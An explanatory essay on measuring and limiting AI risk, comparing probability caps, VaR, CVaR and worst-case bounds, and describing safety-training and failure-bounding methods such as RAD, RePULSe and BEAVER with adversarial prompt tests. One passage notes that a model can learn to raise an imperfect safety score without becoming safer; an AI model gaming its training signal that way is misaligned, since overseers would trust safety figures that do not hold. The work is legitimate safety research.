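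The cap can also discourage a company from spreading its traffic over independent models. Suppose a company runs all its traffic on one model, which has a 4% chance of causing a 100-unit loss. It could move half the traffic to a second, independent model with the same 4% chance of failure, so that each failure loses 50 units. The chance of losing 100 units would fall to 0.16%, but the chance of at least one failure would rise to 7.84%, which could exceed the cap.

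| | One model | Two independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing 50 | 0 | 7.68% |
| Chance of losing 100 | 4% | 0.16% |
| Average loss | 4 | 4 |
| 95% VaR | 0 | 50 |

Splitting the traffic makes the full loss 25 times less likely and leaves the average loss unchanged, but it breaks a cap of 5% on the chance of any loss in a year.

Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, argue that this rarely matters in finance. They prove that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail when losses have a tail exponent above 1, and most financial assets have exponents between 3 and 5. They name two exceptions, which are when VaR is measured at a level that isn't far enough into the tail and when the tails are extremely heavy. They expect such heavy tails in assets whose value usually barely moves but occasionally collapses, such as a currency with a fixed exchange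 rate. AI losses may have tails this heavy, since nearly every query causes no loss and the exponent estimates that Chen and Wang collected for cyber losses are below 1.

The tail level also matters for the two deployments above. At 99%, each has a VaR of 100 and so does the merged business, so merging looks beneficial. The problem arises at 95% because each failure probability is just below the permitted 5%. Developers who do only enough to meet a cap would put their systems just below the limit in the same way.

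A defender of VaR can also reply that the rise to 7.84% reflects a real increase in risk. If any 100-unit loss would bankrupt the owner, the merged business is more likely to go bankrupt than either deployment was alone. The regulator should then cap the chance of any loss across the whole business. Keeping that chance at 5% would require each deployment to have a failure probability of about 2.5%.

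### Separate caps for each level of severity

A regulator can prevent much of the trading of small failures for huge ones by setting several caps, with lower permitted probabilities for larger losses. These caps also limit the average loss. Because the average is the integral of P(L > x), the range between two thresholds can add at most its width times the probability permitted at the lower threshold. The following caps are invented.

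| Loss above | Permitted probability per query | Most that losses up to the next threshold can add to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 cents |
| $100 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 cents |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 9.9 cents |
| $1 million | 1 in 1 billion | No limit without a maximum loss |

Systems A and B both meet these caps. The version of B that destroys a database once in 10,000 queries meets the first cap but exceeds the second tenfold and the third a thousandfold.

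The number of classes depends on how much variation the regulator will accept within each. If the thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, a loss can grow almost 100-fold without changing class. Covering losses from 100 dollars to 1 billion takes four such classes, or seven if the thresholds are a factor of 10 apart. More classes leave less room for trading, but each needs its own line and its own evidence, and failures in the highest classes are too rare to count in a test. For losses in money, four to seven classes seem a reasonable compromise.

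Harms without a price need a separate cap for each kind of harm and, where severity varies, for each level of severity. These caps add up, so ten kinds of failure, each permitted once in 1,000 queries, could together occur once in 100. The caps must also remain separate. Mohandas allows different weights for different kinds of violation, but the weights do not affect the chance constraint, which depends only on whether an answer contains any violation.

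### What remains in the top class

Adding more classes cannot limit the size of losses in the highest class, because that class has no upper threshold. In the table above, the first three rows limit the average loss from smaller harms to about 30 cents per query. The top class can add another dollar per query if the largest possible loss is 1 billion dollars, or 1,000 dollars if it is 1 trillion.

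Ignoring the size of the loss does not matter if the catastrophe is all-or-nothing. System B either destroys a database, at a cost of 1 million dollars, or does no damage. Its average loss is the probability of failure times 1 million dollars, so versions of B rank the same by probability of failure as by average loss. Majumdar and Pavone likewise consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not when losses can vary in size.

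Most catastrophes vary in size. Suppose the top class covers any accident that kills more than 1,000 people, and the probability of such an accident is capped at 1 in a million per year. The cap then permits an average of anywhere from about 0.001 deaths a year, if such accidents kill just over 1,000 people, to about 8,000, if they kill everyone on Earth. Lowering the cap to 1 in 10 million would reduce both figures tenfold, but the larger would still be about 8 million times the smaller.

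## Is the average of the worst outcomes, CVaR, a better target?

A cap on the probability of accidents that kill more than 1,000 people treats 1,001 deaths the same as 8 billion. Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) distinguishes between them because it averages the worst outcomes. For instance, a regulator could require that the worst millionth of possible years average no more than 100 deaths. If the only possible accident killed 1,000 people, its probability could be at most 1 in 10 million per year. If it killed everyone, the limit would be 1 in 80 trillion.

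CVaR also avoids the problem that Value at Risk (VaR) has with merged businesses, and developers can train models to minimize it. But someone has to choose the tail level and score the severity of every serious harm, including harms that have never happened.

### A formula for CVaR

When losses vary continuously, VaR at tail level α is the amount v that a share 1 − α of losses exceed, and CVaR is the average of those losses. Each of them equals v plus its excess over v, so:

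CVaR = v + E[(L − v)⁺] / (1 − α)

Here (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Dividing by 1 − α turns an average over all outcomes into an average over the tail.

This version requires finding v first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that the same number comes from a search over all possible thresholds t:

CVaR = minimum over t of { t + E[(L − t)⁺] / (1 − α) }

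Raising t by one dollar raises the first term by one dollar and lowers the second by about P(L > t)/(1 − α) dollars, because every loss above t now exceeds it by a dollar less. When t is below v, more than 1 − α of losses exceed it, so the expression falls as t rises, and when t is above v, the expression rises. The expression is therefore lowest at t = v, where it equals CVaR. A computer can find this point easily because the expression has a single valley, and the search also gives VaR.

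Nearly every query causes no loss, so AI losses do not vary continuously. The worst 1% of System A's queries, for example, consist of the 1 in 1,000 that fail and another 9 in 1,000 that do not. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) extended CVaR to such cases in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, and the minimum formula still holds.

### The tail level decides between Systems A and B

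System A, the shopping assistant, loses 10 dollars on 1 query in 1,000. For t between 0 and 10, the expression to minimise is t + 0.001 × (10 − t)/(1 − α). At α = 0.999 this equals 10 dollars for every t in that range, so CVaR is 10 dollars. At α = 0.999999 the minimum is at t = 10, and CVaR is again 10 dollars. System B destroys a million-dollar database on 1 query in 100 million, an average loss of 1 cent per query. Its minimum is at t = 0 for both values of α, so its CVaR is 1 cent divided by 1 − α, which is 10 dollars at α = 0.999 and 10,000 dollars at α = 0.999999.

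| Tail level α | Queries in the tail | CVaR of System A | CVaR of System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 0.999 | Worst 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $10 |
| 0.999999 | Worst 1 in 1 million | $10 | $10,000 |
| 0.99999999 | Worst 1 in 100 million | $10 | $1 million |

The systems tie at every tail level up to 0.999, and B is worse at every level above that. Under a CVaR limit of 100 dollars, both systems would pass at 0.999 but only A at 0.999999. Choosing the level is a value judgement about how much extra weight a rare disaster should get compared with frequent small losses. No calculation can settle that, so the choice belongs with whoever sets the limit.

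Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, found no generally accepted procedure for choosing the CVaR level in any field that uses the measure. Analysts usually take the level from a regulation or try several values. In energy planning they often use tails between the worst 10% and the worst 1%, and A and B would tie in that range.

A CVaR limit must also state the unit of exposure along with the tail level, because the unit can change how systems compare. At α = 0.99, both systems have a CVaR of 1 dollar per query. Measured per day, A's CVaR is about 10,800 dollars because its daily total hardly varies, while B's is 1 million dollars because it destroys a database on about one day in a hundred.

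### Failures that only count as yes or no

Many safety tests record only whether each answer fails. If a failure has a loss of 1 and happens with probability p, the expression is a straight line between t = 0 and t = 1, so its minimum is at one end:

CVaR = min(1, p/(1 − α))

CVaR adds nothing to the failure probability until someone scores how severe each failure is. If every failure counts as 1 and every success as 0, a model that fails on 0.2% of queries has a CVaR of 0.2 at α = 0.99, and limiting that CVaR to 0.5 is the same as capping the failure probability at 0.5%. CVaR can even hide differences between models, since models that fail on 2% and 20% of queries both score 1.

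### Coherence and merged deployments

Once losses do have sizes, CVaR meets all four requirements that Artzner and colleagues set for a coherent risk measure. In terms of the deposits that Majumdar and Pavone's fictional certification agency demands from robot owners, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another in every situation, its deposit must be at least as large.
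- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of 100 dollars raises the deposit by 100 dollars.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is never more than the sum of their separate deposits.

VaR fails only the last property, that the risk of a combined loss is no larger than the sum of the separate risks. CVaR satisfies it, which follows from the minimum formula. If we add the best t for each of two losses and use the sum as the threshold for the combined loss, the combined loss can't exceed that threshold by more than the sum of the separate excesses. The formula's expression for the combined loss at that threshold is therefore no larger than the sum of the two CVaRs. The CVaR of the combined loss is the minimum of that expression over all t, so it can't be larger either.

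When two independent deployments each have a 4% chance of losing 100 units in a year, each has a CVaR of 0.04 × 100/0.05 = 80 at α = 0.95. After a merger, the worst 5% of years consist of 0.16% in which the company loses 200 and 4.84% in which it loses 100, so its CVaR is about 103, well below the separate total of 160. VaR, by contrast, rises from zero to 100. CVaR also falls when a company splits its traffic between two independent models, from 80 to about 52, while VaR rises from zero to 50.

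Majumdar and Pavone add two further requirements, which CVaR also meets. Losses with the same distribution must get the same deposit, and combining losses that always rise and fall together must not reduce the total deposit. If both deployments used the same model and always failed in the same years, their combined CVaR would be 160.

But coherence does not single out CVaR, because the average and the worst case are also coherent. Positive homogeneity is also not always reasonable. A company that can survive a loss of 100 but not 200 would regard the larger loss as more than twice as bad. If a single loss would bankrupt an owner, that owner still needs a cap on the probability of any loss.

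### Buffered failure probability

Structural engineers usually limit the probability that a load exceeds a structure's strength. In *On Buffered Failure Probability in Design and Optimization of Structures*, Rockafellar and Royset (2010) proposed replacing that probability with the buffered failure probability, which is based on CVaR. It is the probability of the group of worst outcomes whose average equals the failure threshold. It is never lower than the ordinary failure probability, because the group includes a buffer of near misses along with the failures.

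One example compares two designs that must carry a load of 100. Both have an average strength of about 150 and a failure probability of 0.0429%. In the first design, strength follows a normal distribution, so it can fall far short of the load. In the second, strength is never below 98.4. The probability of a shortfall of more than 2 is 0.0263% for the first design and zero for the second. The buffered failure probability correctly ranks the second design as safer, at 0.0965% compared with 0.113% for the first, but a gap of 17% is small for such different tails.

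Capping the buffered probability at 1 − α is the same as requiring CVaR at tail level α to stay below the threshold, so a regulator used to probability caps can state a CVaR limit in familiar terms. With a threshold of 100 dollars, System B has a buffered probability of 1 in 10,000, because its worst 1 in 10,000 queries average exactly 100 dollars. The version of B that destroys a database once in 10,000 queries loses an average of 100 dollars over all its queries, so its buffered probability is 100%. It just meets a plain probability cap of 1 in 10,000 but exceeds a buffered cap of the same size by a factor of 10,000.

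Rockafellar and Royset also argue that the buffered version is easier to optimise. A plain failure count jumps between 0 and 1 at the threshold, so it doesn't change as a failure gets milder, while the buffered version does. If a structure's shortfall is a convex function of its design, and the cost and other constraints are convex too, every local optimum under the buffered cap is also the best overall. Neural networks aren't convex, so AI developers get the smoother signal without that guarantee.

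### Why bank regulators switched

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk, a change that Majumdar and Pavone date to 2014. The old rules required banks to hold capital against their 99% VaR. The new rules use 97.5% CVaR, which they call expected shortfall. The Committee made the change mainly because, under VaR, a bank could take on rare, very large risks without having to hold more capital.

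Because the tail level drops from 99% to 97.5%, switching from VaR to CVaR doesn't raise every bank's requirement. If losses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the 99% VaR is 2.33σ above the average and the 97.5% CVaR is 2.34σ above, so the requirement barely changes. With a Pareto tail, the 97.5% CVaR is 11% higher than the 99% VaR at a tail exponent of 3 and 63% higher at 1.5. The lower level also provides more data, since a trading year of 250 days has about six days in the worst 2.5% but only two or three in the worst 1%.

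AI regulators could, like bank regulators, set a CVaR limit that matches the old limit for ordinary losses and is stricter only for heavy tails. But they lack comparable data, because banks record a gain or loss in money every day, while nobody records the harm from each chatbot answer.

### Training a language model on its worst answers

AI researchers have mostly tried CVaR as a training target. Chittepu and colleagues developed Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares a model's harmfulness scores with those of a reference model, the same model before safety training. The method ranks each model's answers from least to most harmful and compares the scores at each position. If the new model's score is no higher at any position, its costs are smaller in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. RAD relaxes this to a required total improvement κ:

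∫ w(q) × (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))⁺ dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the score at position q, which runs from 0 for the least harmful answer to 1 for the most harmful. The weight w(q) sets how much each position counts. The same weights define a spectral risk measure:

risk = ∫ w(q) × Q(q) dq

The weights must add up to 1 and never decrease as answers get more harmful. Equal weights give the average. Weights of zero below α and 1/(1 − α) above it give CVaR. Weights that rise smoothly, such as w(q) = 2q, lie between these two.

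The constraint counts improvements but ignores positions where the new model is worse. With equal weights and κ = 10, a model could lower the milder half of its scores by 20 points, raise the worse half by 4, and still comply. Chittepu and colleagues guarantee the full reduction in risk only if the new model is not worse at any position, which they say is typically close to true by the end of training.

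The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with seven weightings. The scores came from models trained on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmfulness. The main baseline was Safe RLHF, which limits the average score. The researchers tested the models on new BeaverTails prompts and on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful.

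| Version | BeaverTails answers that the cost model rated safe | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR at α = 0.9 | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

The CVaR version had a better tail than Safe RLHF but a worse average, losing about 9% of the improvement Safe RLHF had made. It was also less helpful, whereas exponential weights improved the tail without reducing helpfulness. On HarmBench, the CVaR version led Safe RLHF by less than 4 points, while its results varied by about 7 points between training runs. The exponential version's lead of 8 points is more convincing. All the RAD versions and Safe RLHF clearly beat the model without safety training, so most of the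 gain came from having a safety constraint at all.

These weights are also too mild for very rare failures. With w(q) = 2q, Systems A and B would both score 2 cents per query, and with RAD's CVaR weights both would score 10 cents. A tail of 10% makes sense for prompts that often lead to harmful answers, but in ordinary traffic nearly all of that tail would be harmless queries.

### One model for several tail levels

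Liu and colleagues leave the choice of tail level open by training a model that takes it as an input. A second network, trained jointly with the model, predicts the threshold t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for each prompt and tail level. The researchers trained on the worst 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of answers and tested at the levels in between.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. On prompts about harmful topics, with higher scores meaning safer answers, the average over the worst 20% was:

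- −2.8 before training
- 5.6 for a model trained on the worst 90% of answers, which is close to training on the average
- 8.6 for a model trained on exactly the worst 20%
- 8.5 for the adjustable model

Training on something close to the average therefore left a clearly worse tail. On the same prompts, a model trained on the worst 10% of outcomes scored 9.1 over the worst 80%, only slightly below the 9.2 of a model trained on the worst 80%. The score doesn't measure helpfulness, so these figures can't show whether the model trained on the worst 10% gave less useful answers.

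Two developers could both report "CVaR at 90%" and mean different things, depending on whether they pool prompts before calculating it. Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, so prompts that never draw a harmful answer can offset one that always does. RAD pools prompts and answers before ranking them, so answers to the worst prompts stay in the tail.

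A user who can adjust the level can also loosen it. For medical, legal and emergency uses, Liu and colleagues recommend restricting users to a tested range, logging their choices and keeping separate safety filters.

### A learned score is not measured harm

Like Safe RLHF, both methods train against a learned cost score rather than actual losses. RAD's cost model learns from pairs of answers, and the gap between two scores represents how likely people are to judge one answer more harmful than the other. A gap of 4.6 points means a 99% probability, and a gap of 6.9 points means 99.9%.

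CVaR averages the sizes of the worst outcomes, so it depends more than a failure count does on whether the scores measure the size of the harm. Scores based on people's comparisons of answers may not. People might judge instructions for picking a lock worse than a rude joke 99% of the time, and instructions for spreading a lethal virus worse than the same joke 99.9% of the time. The virus answer would score only 2.3 points higher than the lock-picking answer, although it could do millions of times more damage. A low CVaR on such scores means that people would find even the model's worst answers fairly acceptable, but it does not limit deaths or money lost.

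Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn to raise an imperfect score without becoming safer. They had a separate language model judge the answers, and its judgments largely matched their ranking of the methods. For a better check, they suggest having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. Even those scores would need a link to real consequences before a regulator could use them in a limit.

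### Severity scores for rare harms are guesses

CVaR can be very sensitive to the scores assigned to severe harms. Suppose nine-tenths of an assistant's tail consists of minor privacy leaks, scored at 1,000 dollars each, and one-tenth consists of severe leaks. CVaR is 10,900 dollars if a severe leak is scored at 100,000 dollars, but 100,900 dollars if it is scored at 1 million. An analyst with few or no past cases of a severe leak has little basis for choosing between those scores.

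Defenders of CVaR can reply that the other measures need severity scores too. An average uses the same scores, and separate probability caps for each level of severity require someone to assign every harm to a level. A rough score is also often enough to compare systems. At α = 0.9999, System A's CVaR is 10 dollars and System B's is one ten-thousandth of the value of a destroyed database. B is therefore worse if a database is worth more than 100,000 dollars, and the analyst has to decide only whether it is.

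The reply works when the plausible values all lie on one side. It doesn't help with deaths or leaked medical histories if nobody will put them on the same scale as money. A regulator could set one CVaR limit on deaths and another on money, but no single CVaR could cover both.

### A few samples decide the estimate

To estimate CVaR from a test, an auditor replaces the expected value in the formula with the average over the tested queries. With a million queries and α = 0.9999, the estimate depends only on the worst 100. System B's true CVaR at that level is 100 dollars, but the test will almost certainly include no failures, so the estimate will be zero. If the test includes a destroyed database, the estimate will be at least 10,000 dollars, so neither result is close to the true value.

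The same scarcity affects training, because a model learns directly only from the answers it produces, and it produces fewer bad ones as it improves. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) notes that CVaR training usually needs many samples for this reason. The paper's method, RePULSe, trains a second model to write the bad answers that the main model is still most likely to give, then makes the main model less likely to give them.

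The first test of RePULSe used a tiny model with one prompt and two-token answers, so that the exact probability of a bad answer could be calculated. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe continued to reduce it, with almost the same average reward. Each RePULSe training step took about twice as much computing, but RePULSe still did better when every method had the same number of samples.

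Targeted sampling is a good answer to the training problem, but it is weaker as evidence for a limit because the second model searches only for answers that already score badly. Another problem is how many samples an auditor would need for a credible tail estimate.

### Backtesting is harder than for VaR

Backtesting compares a forecast of risk with the losses that followed. To backtest VaR, an auditor counts the days on which losses exceeded the forecast. A 99% daily VaR should be exceeded on two or three days in a trading year, so ten such days suggest that the forecast was too low. For CVaR, the auditor must also check whether the losses on those days were as large as forecast, and one extreme day can dominate the comparison. Statisticians can score competing VaR forecasts so that an honest forecast does best on average, but no such score exists for CVaR alone. The Basel rules use CVaR,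 which they call expected shortfall, to set capital, but they still use VaR counts for backtesting.

One reply is that statisticians have found ways to score VaR and CVaR forecasts together. Another is that an auditor can count how often losses exceed VaR at several levels beyond α, since CVaR is the average of VaR over all those levels. If its losses varied continuously, a service with a million queries a day would average about 1,000 losses a day above a correct 99.9% VaR and about 10 above a correct 99.999% VaR, which is far more data than a bank has. The extra data helps with frequent losses that vary in size, such as mistaken payments, but not with System B, whose entire CVaR comes from the worst 1 in 100 million queries.

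### Losses below the tail and far beyond it

CVaR does not reflect changes below the tail. If System A began to fail on 1 query in 100, its average loss would rise tenfold, but its CVaR at α = 0.9999 would still be 10 dollars. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) uses a weighted sum of the average and CVaR to steer image generators without retraining them. In the paper's experiments, this improved the worst images while keeping the average competitive, although the scores measured how attractive or compressible an image was, not whether it was harmful. Such a sum would be a poor choice for a limit, because with equal weights, A's tenfold increase in failures would raise it by less than 1%. Separate limits on the average and on CVaR would catch the change.

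If losses have a very heavy tail, with an exponent of 1 or less, CVaR is infinite, like the average, unless something caps the largest possible loss, and then it depends on the cap. With an exponent of 0.7 and a smallest loss of 1,000 dollars per incident, the 99% VaR is about 720,000 dollars whether the cap is 1 billion or 1 trillion dollars. The 99% CVaR is about 19 million dollars with the lower cap and 165 million with the higher one. A CVaR limit on such losses therefore needs a credible maximum loss.

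## Can AI systems be held to a worst-case bound?

A worst-case bound must hold for everything in a stated set. When the tail of the loss distribution is very heavy, a CVaR limit needs a maximum loss, which a worst-case bound can supply. The strictest bound for a language model would be that no input ever leads to a harmful output. Hardly any useful model can meet it, but developers, operators and insurers can state weaker bounds over smaller sets.

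### Why a language model can write anything

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(token i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours high-scoring tokens. An exponential is always above zero, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. A model that samples this way can therefore reply to any prompt with any text that fits within its length limit.

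The probability may be extremely small. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the answer will appear about once in 10^300 attempts. The strict bound treats that answer the same as one that appears every day.

Developers can make some answers impossible by truncating sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. But truncation removes unlikely answers, and a harmful answer may be a likely one. In *BEAVER*, which presents a method for bounding failure probabilities, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave the small open model Qwen3-4B 300 adversarial prompts meant to draw out insecure code. Under greedy decoding the model has only one possible answer to each prompt, and for 85 prompts that answer was insecure.

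Filters have a similar weakness. A filter that blocks every answer containing a listed word never releases that word. But nobody has a complete list of harmful answers, so filters for harmful content often rely on a trained classifier, which makes mistakes. Anyone can also run the model without the filter if its weights are public. Refusing every request would meet the strict bound but make the system useless.

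### Bounding the failure probability for one prompt

BEAVER computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model fails on a given prompt, rather than guaranteeing that it never fails. It requires the model's token probabilities and an automatic check that marks each complete answer as a pass or a fail.

The method builds a tree of possible answers in which each branch adds a token. At every step it picks the most probable unresolved branch. If that branch is a complete answer, the check labels it. Otherwise, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all the tokens that could come next. At any point:

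lower bound = total probability of answers that failed the check

upper bound = lower bound + total probability of everything unresolved

The worst case here is that every unresolved answer fails, and the upper bound is the failure rate in that case. These bounds are certain, whereas bounds from random sampling hold only with some level of confidence.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented model that has to write a command for listing files. An answer fails if it contains certain dangerous commands, such as one for deleting files. After eight runs of the model, three harmless answers have passed, with a total probability of 58%, and one that deletes users' files has failed, with a probability of 9%. The remaining 33% of the probability is unresolved, so the failure probability is between 9% and 42%.

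They then tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 adversarial prompts for each of three tasks and answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens. They called a prompt risky if the failure probability was certainly above 10%, safe if it was certainly no higher, and open if the bounds could not settle it. The results for toxic language were:

| Model | Risky | Safe | Open | Average bounds on failure probability |
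|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 9% to 32% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 21% to 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 61% to 99.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 68% to 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 76% to 98% |

These bounds are tight enough to separate the two Qwen3 models from the other three, but far too loose to show that a model meets a strict limit. To prove a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, BEAVER would have to leave less than 1 in 10,000 of the probability unresolved. In its most thorough search of Qwen3-4B, it left an average of 15% unresolved for code and 18% for toxic language. Each time the probability at which the search stops was reduced tenfold, the search took five to seven times as many runs of the model.

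Bounding short answers takes a modest amount of computation. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt for code and toxic language, and checked all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two for the largest model). But the number of possible answers grows rapidly with length, and many real answers run to hundreds of tokens. For models that reason before they answer, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the final answer.

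Truncated sampling makes the bounds much tighter. When the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.7 and restricted Qwen3-4B to at most its 20 most likely tokens per step, the unresolved share fell to about 1% for code and 4% for toxic language. A developer who deploys a model with settings like these can bound its behaviour, but the bounds no longer apply if a user changes the settings.

Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal features to guide a search for harmful answers. The total probability of the harmful answers found is a lower bound on the probability of all harmful answers, even if those features mislead the search. The method can therefore show that a model is unsafe, but it cannot establish that a model is safe.

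Nazeri and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, with answers of up to 128 tokens. Each experiment took about an hour on one graphics processor. When they asked Llama-3.2-3B how to make a bomb, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was about 4 in 10 million. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, which gave an upper bound of 5.2% with 95% confidence. The upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower one, so the true probability is very uncertain.

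In a 2026 revision of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with the rival method on 50 prompts per task. They used their own implementation of the rival method and gave both methods the same computing budget. On toxic language from Gemma-3-12B, the rival method proved 20 prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 47 risky.

Both methods depend on the check that defines a failure. Nazeri and colleagues counted a reply to the bomb question as harmful if it named any of three chemicals, so their bound doesn't cover dangerous advice that avoids those names. Neither method covers all prompts, and a large deployment will eventually receive some of the riskiest ones. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results to many prompts by sampling them, but the extended results hold with statistical confidence rather than certainty.

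### The worst case over probabilities

Another approach keeps the list of outcomes fixed and lets their probabilities vary. Suppose an auditor estimates that outcome i, with loss L_i, has probability p_i. The true probabilities q_i may differ, but they add up to 1 and none exceeds its estimate by more than a factor of 1/(1 − α):

0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i/(1 − α)

*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) identifies this as the set behind CVaR. The highest expected loss that any q in the set can produce is exactly the CVaR at tail level α. To see why, take any threshold t:

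Σ q_i L_i = t + Σ q_i (L_i − t) ≤ t + Σ q_i (L_i − t)⁺ ≤ t + E[(L − t)⁺]/(1 − α)

The equality holds because the q_i add up to 1. The next step replaces negative terms with zero, and the last replaces each q_i with its maximum. The result is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise over t to find CVaR, so no permitted q can give an expected loss above CVaR.

One choice of q reaches the bound by giving each outcome its maximum allowed probability, starting with the worst, until the total is 1. This q covers exactly the worst 1 − α of the original distribution, so its expected loss is the average loss over that tail, which is CVaR.

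For System B, the agent that destroys a million-dollar database once in 100 million queries, a tail level of 0.9999 allows for a true failure probability up to 10,000 times the estimate. At that upper limit, B would fail once in 10,000 queries and lose an average of 100 dollars per query, which equals its CVaR. A CVaR limit therefore also limits average loss, even if the auditor has underestimated the chance of a disaster by as much as the tail level allows. A regulator can choose the tail level based on how far off the estimates could be. If they could be too low by a factor of 100, the matching level is 0.99.

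*On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) discusses a theorem that every coherent risk measure is the worst expected loss over some set of distributions. The measure is the average loss if the set contains only the auditor's estimate, and the worst-case loss if it contains every distribution over the listed outcomes. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes a set that limits how far probabilities can fall as well as how far they can rise. The worst expected loss over that set is a weighted sum of the average and CVaR. For instance, if each true probability is between 0.5 and 50.5 times its estimate, the worst expected loss is half the average plus half the 99% CVaR.

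CVaR offers no protection against an outcome that the auditor left out, because multiplying a probability of zero by 10,000 still gives zero. An auditor who trusts only the average and the standard deviation could instead allow every distribution that matches them. The worst-case VaR and the worst-case CVaR are then equal, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains, and both are:

average + standard deviation × √(α/(1 − α))

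System B loses an average of 10,000 dollars a day, with a standard deviation of about 100,000 dollars. Its 99% daily VaR is zero because it fails on slightly fewer than 1% of days. The formula allows for an unknown distribution and gives about 1 million dollars, so it accounts for the rare losses that VaR misses. However, it requires a reliable estimate of the standard deviation, which is not finite when the tail exponent is 2 or less.

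### Capping the consequences

An operator can also limit what the model is able to do instead of bounding its behaviour. Suppose a payment server rejects any transfer above 200 dollars and any transfer that would bring an agent's daily total above 1,000 dollars. The agent cannot send more than 1,000 dollars a day, whatever it writes and whoever is attacking it. This bound covers every prompt and every output, which neither BEAVER nor its rival can do. Similarly, an operator could let System B work only on a copy of the database, so that its worst command would destroy only the copy.

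Simeone similarly describes "safe" actions as ones whose results are guaranteed in every situation that fits what the agent has observed, but which do not achieve the best possible performance. A payment cap also costs money. If 2% of legitimate refunds exceed the cap and a person spends $5 worth of time on each of those, the average cost is 10 cents per legitimate refund.

Capping the largest possible loss also makes the average loss easier to audit. If 1,000 test transfers produce no failures, an auditor can be 95% confident that the average loss is below 0.3% of the cap. If the server blocks transfers above 200 dollars, that is 60 cents per transfer.

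A cap works only if it covers every way the harm could happen. An agent that cannot transfer money might still email customer records to a stranger or persuade an employee to make the payment. The operator has to limit the total across all agents, because 5,000 agents with a daily limit of $1,000 each could together lose $5 million a day. The agents must also be unable to change the cap. For a chatbot, much of the possible harm comes from what readers do with its answers, which the operator cannot cap.

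The server can also fail. If a bug has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disabling the check in a given year, the bound does not hold in every case, and the worst-case loss is again everything in the account. Even so, engineers can test a few fixed rules in a payment server far more thoroughly than they can test a language model.

### Insurers' disaster scenarios

Some harms don't pass through a single server where an operator could cap them. Insurers handle such risks by listing disasters and estimating what each would cost. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, requires its member syndicates to estimate their losses in a set of hypothetical disasters. Its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* makes eleven scenarios compulsory in 2026, including a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake and cyber risks. None is specifically about AI, but each syndicate must add two scenarios of its own.

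Lloyd's (2026), in *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk*, sets limits on most of these estimates. A syndicate's forecast loss in a scenario may not exceed 80% of its required capital plus expected profit, or 30% after reinsurance, which is the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. These limits do not depend on how likely the scenario is. If capital and profit total 100 million pounds, the syndicate may accept a scenario loss of 70 million only if reinsurance would pay at least 40 million of it.

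*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI, based on the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail, and all but the smallest insurers in the program must estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) puts the modelled insured losses at $14.6 billion, 88% of them in a type of coverage the program was not designed to handle. The program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

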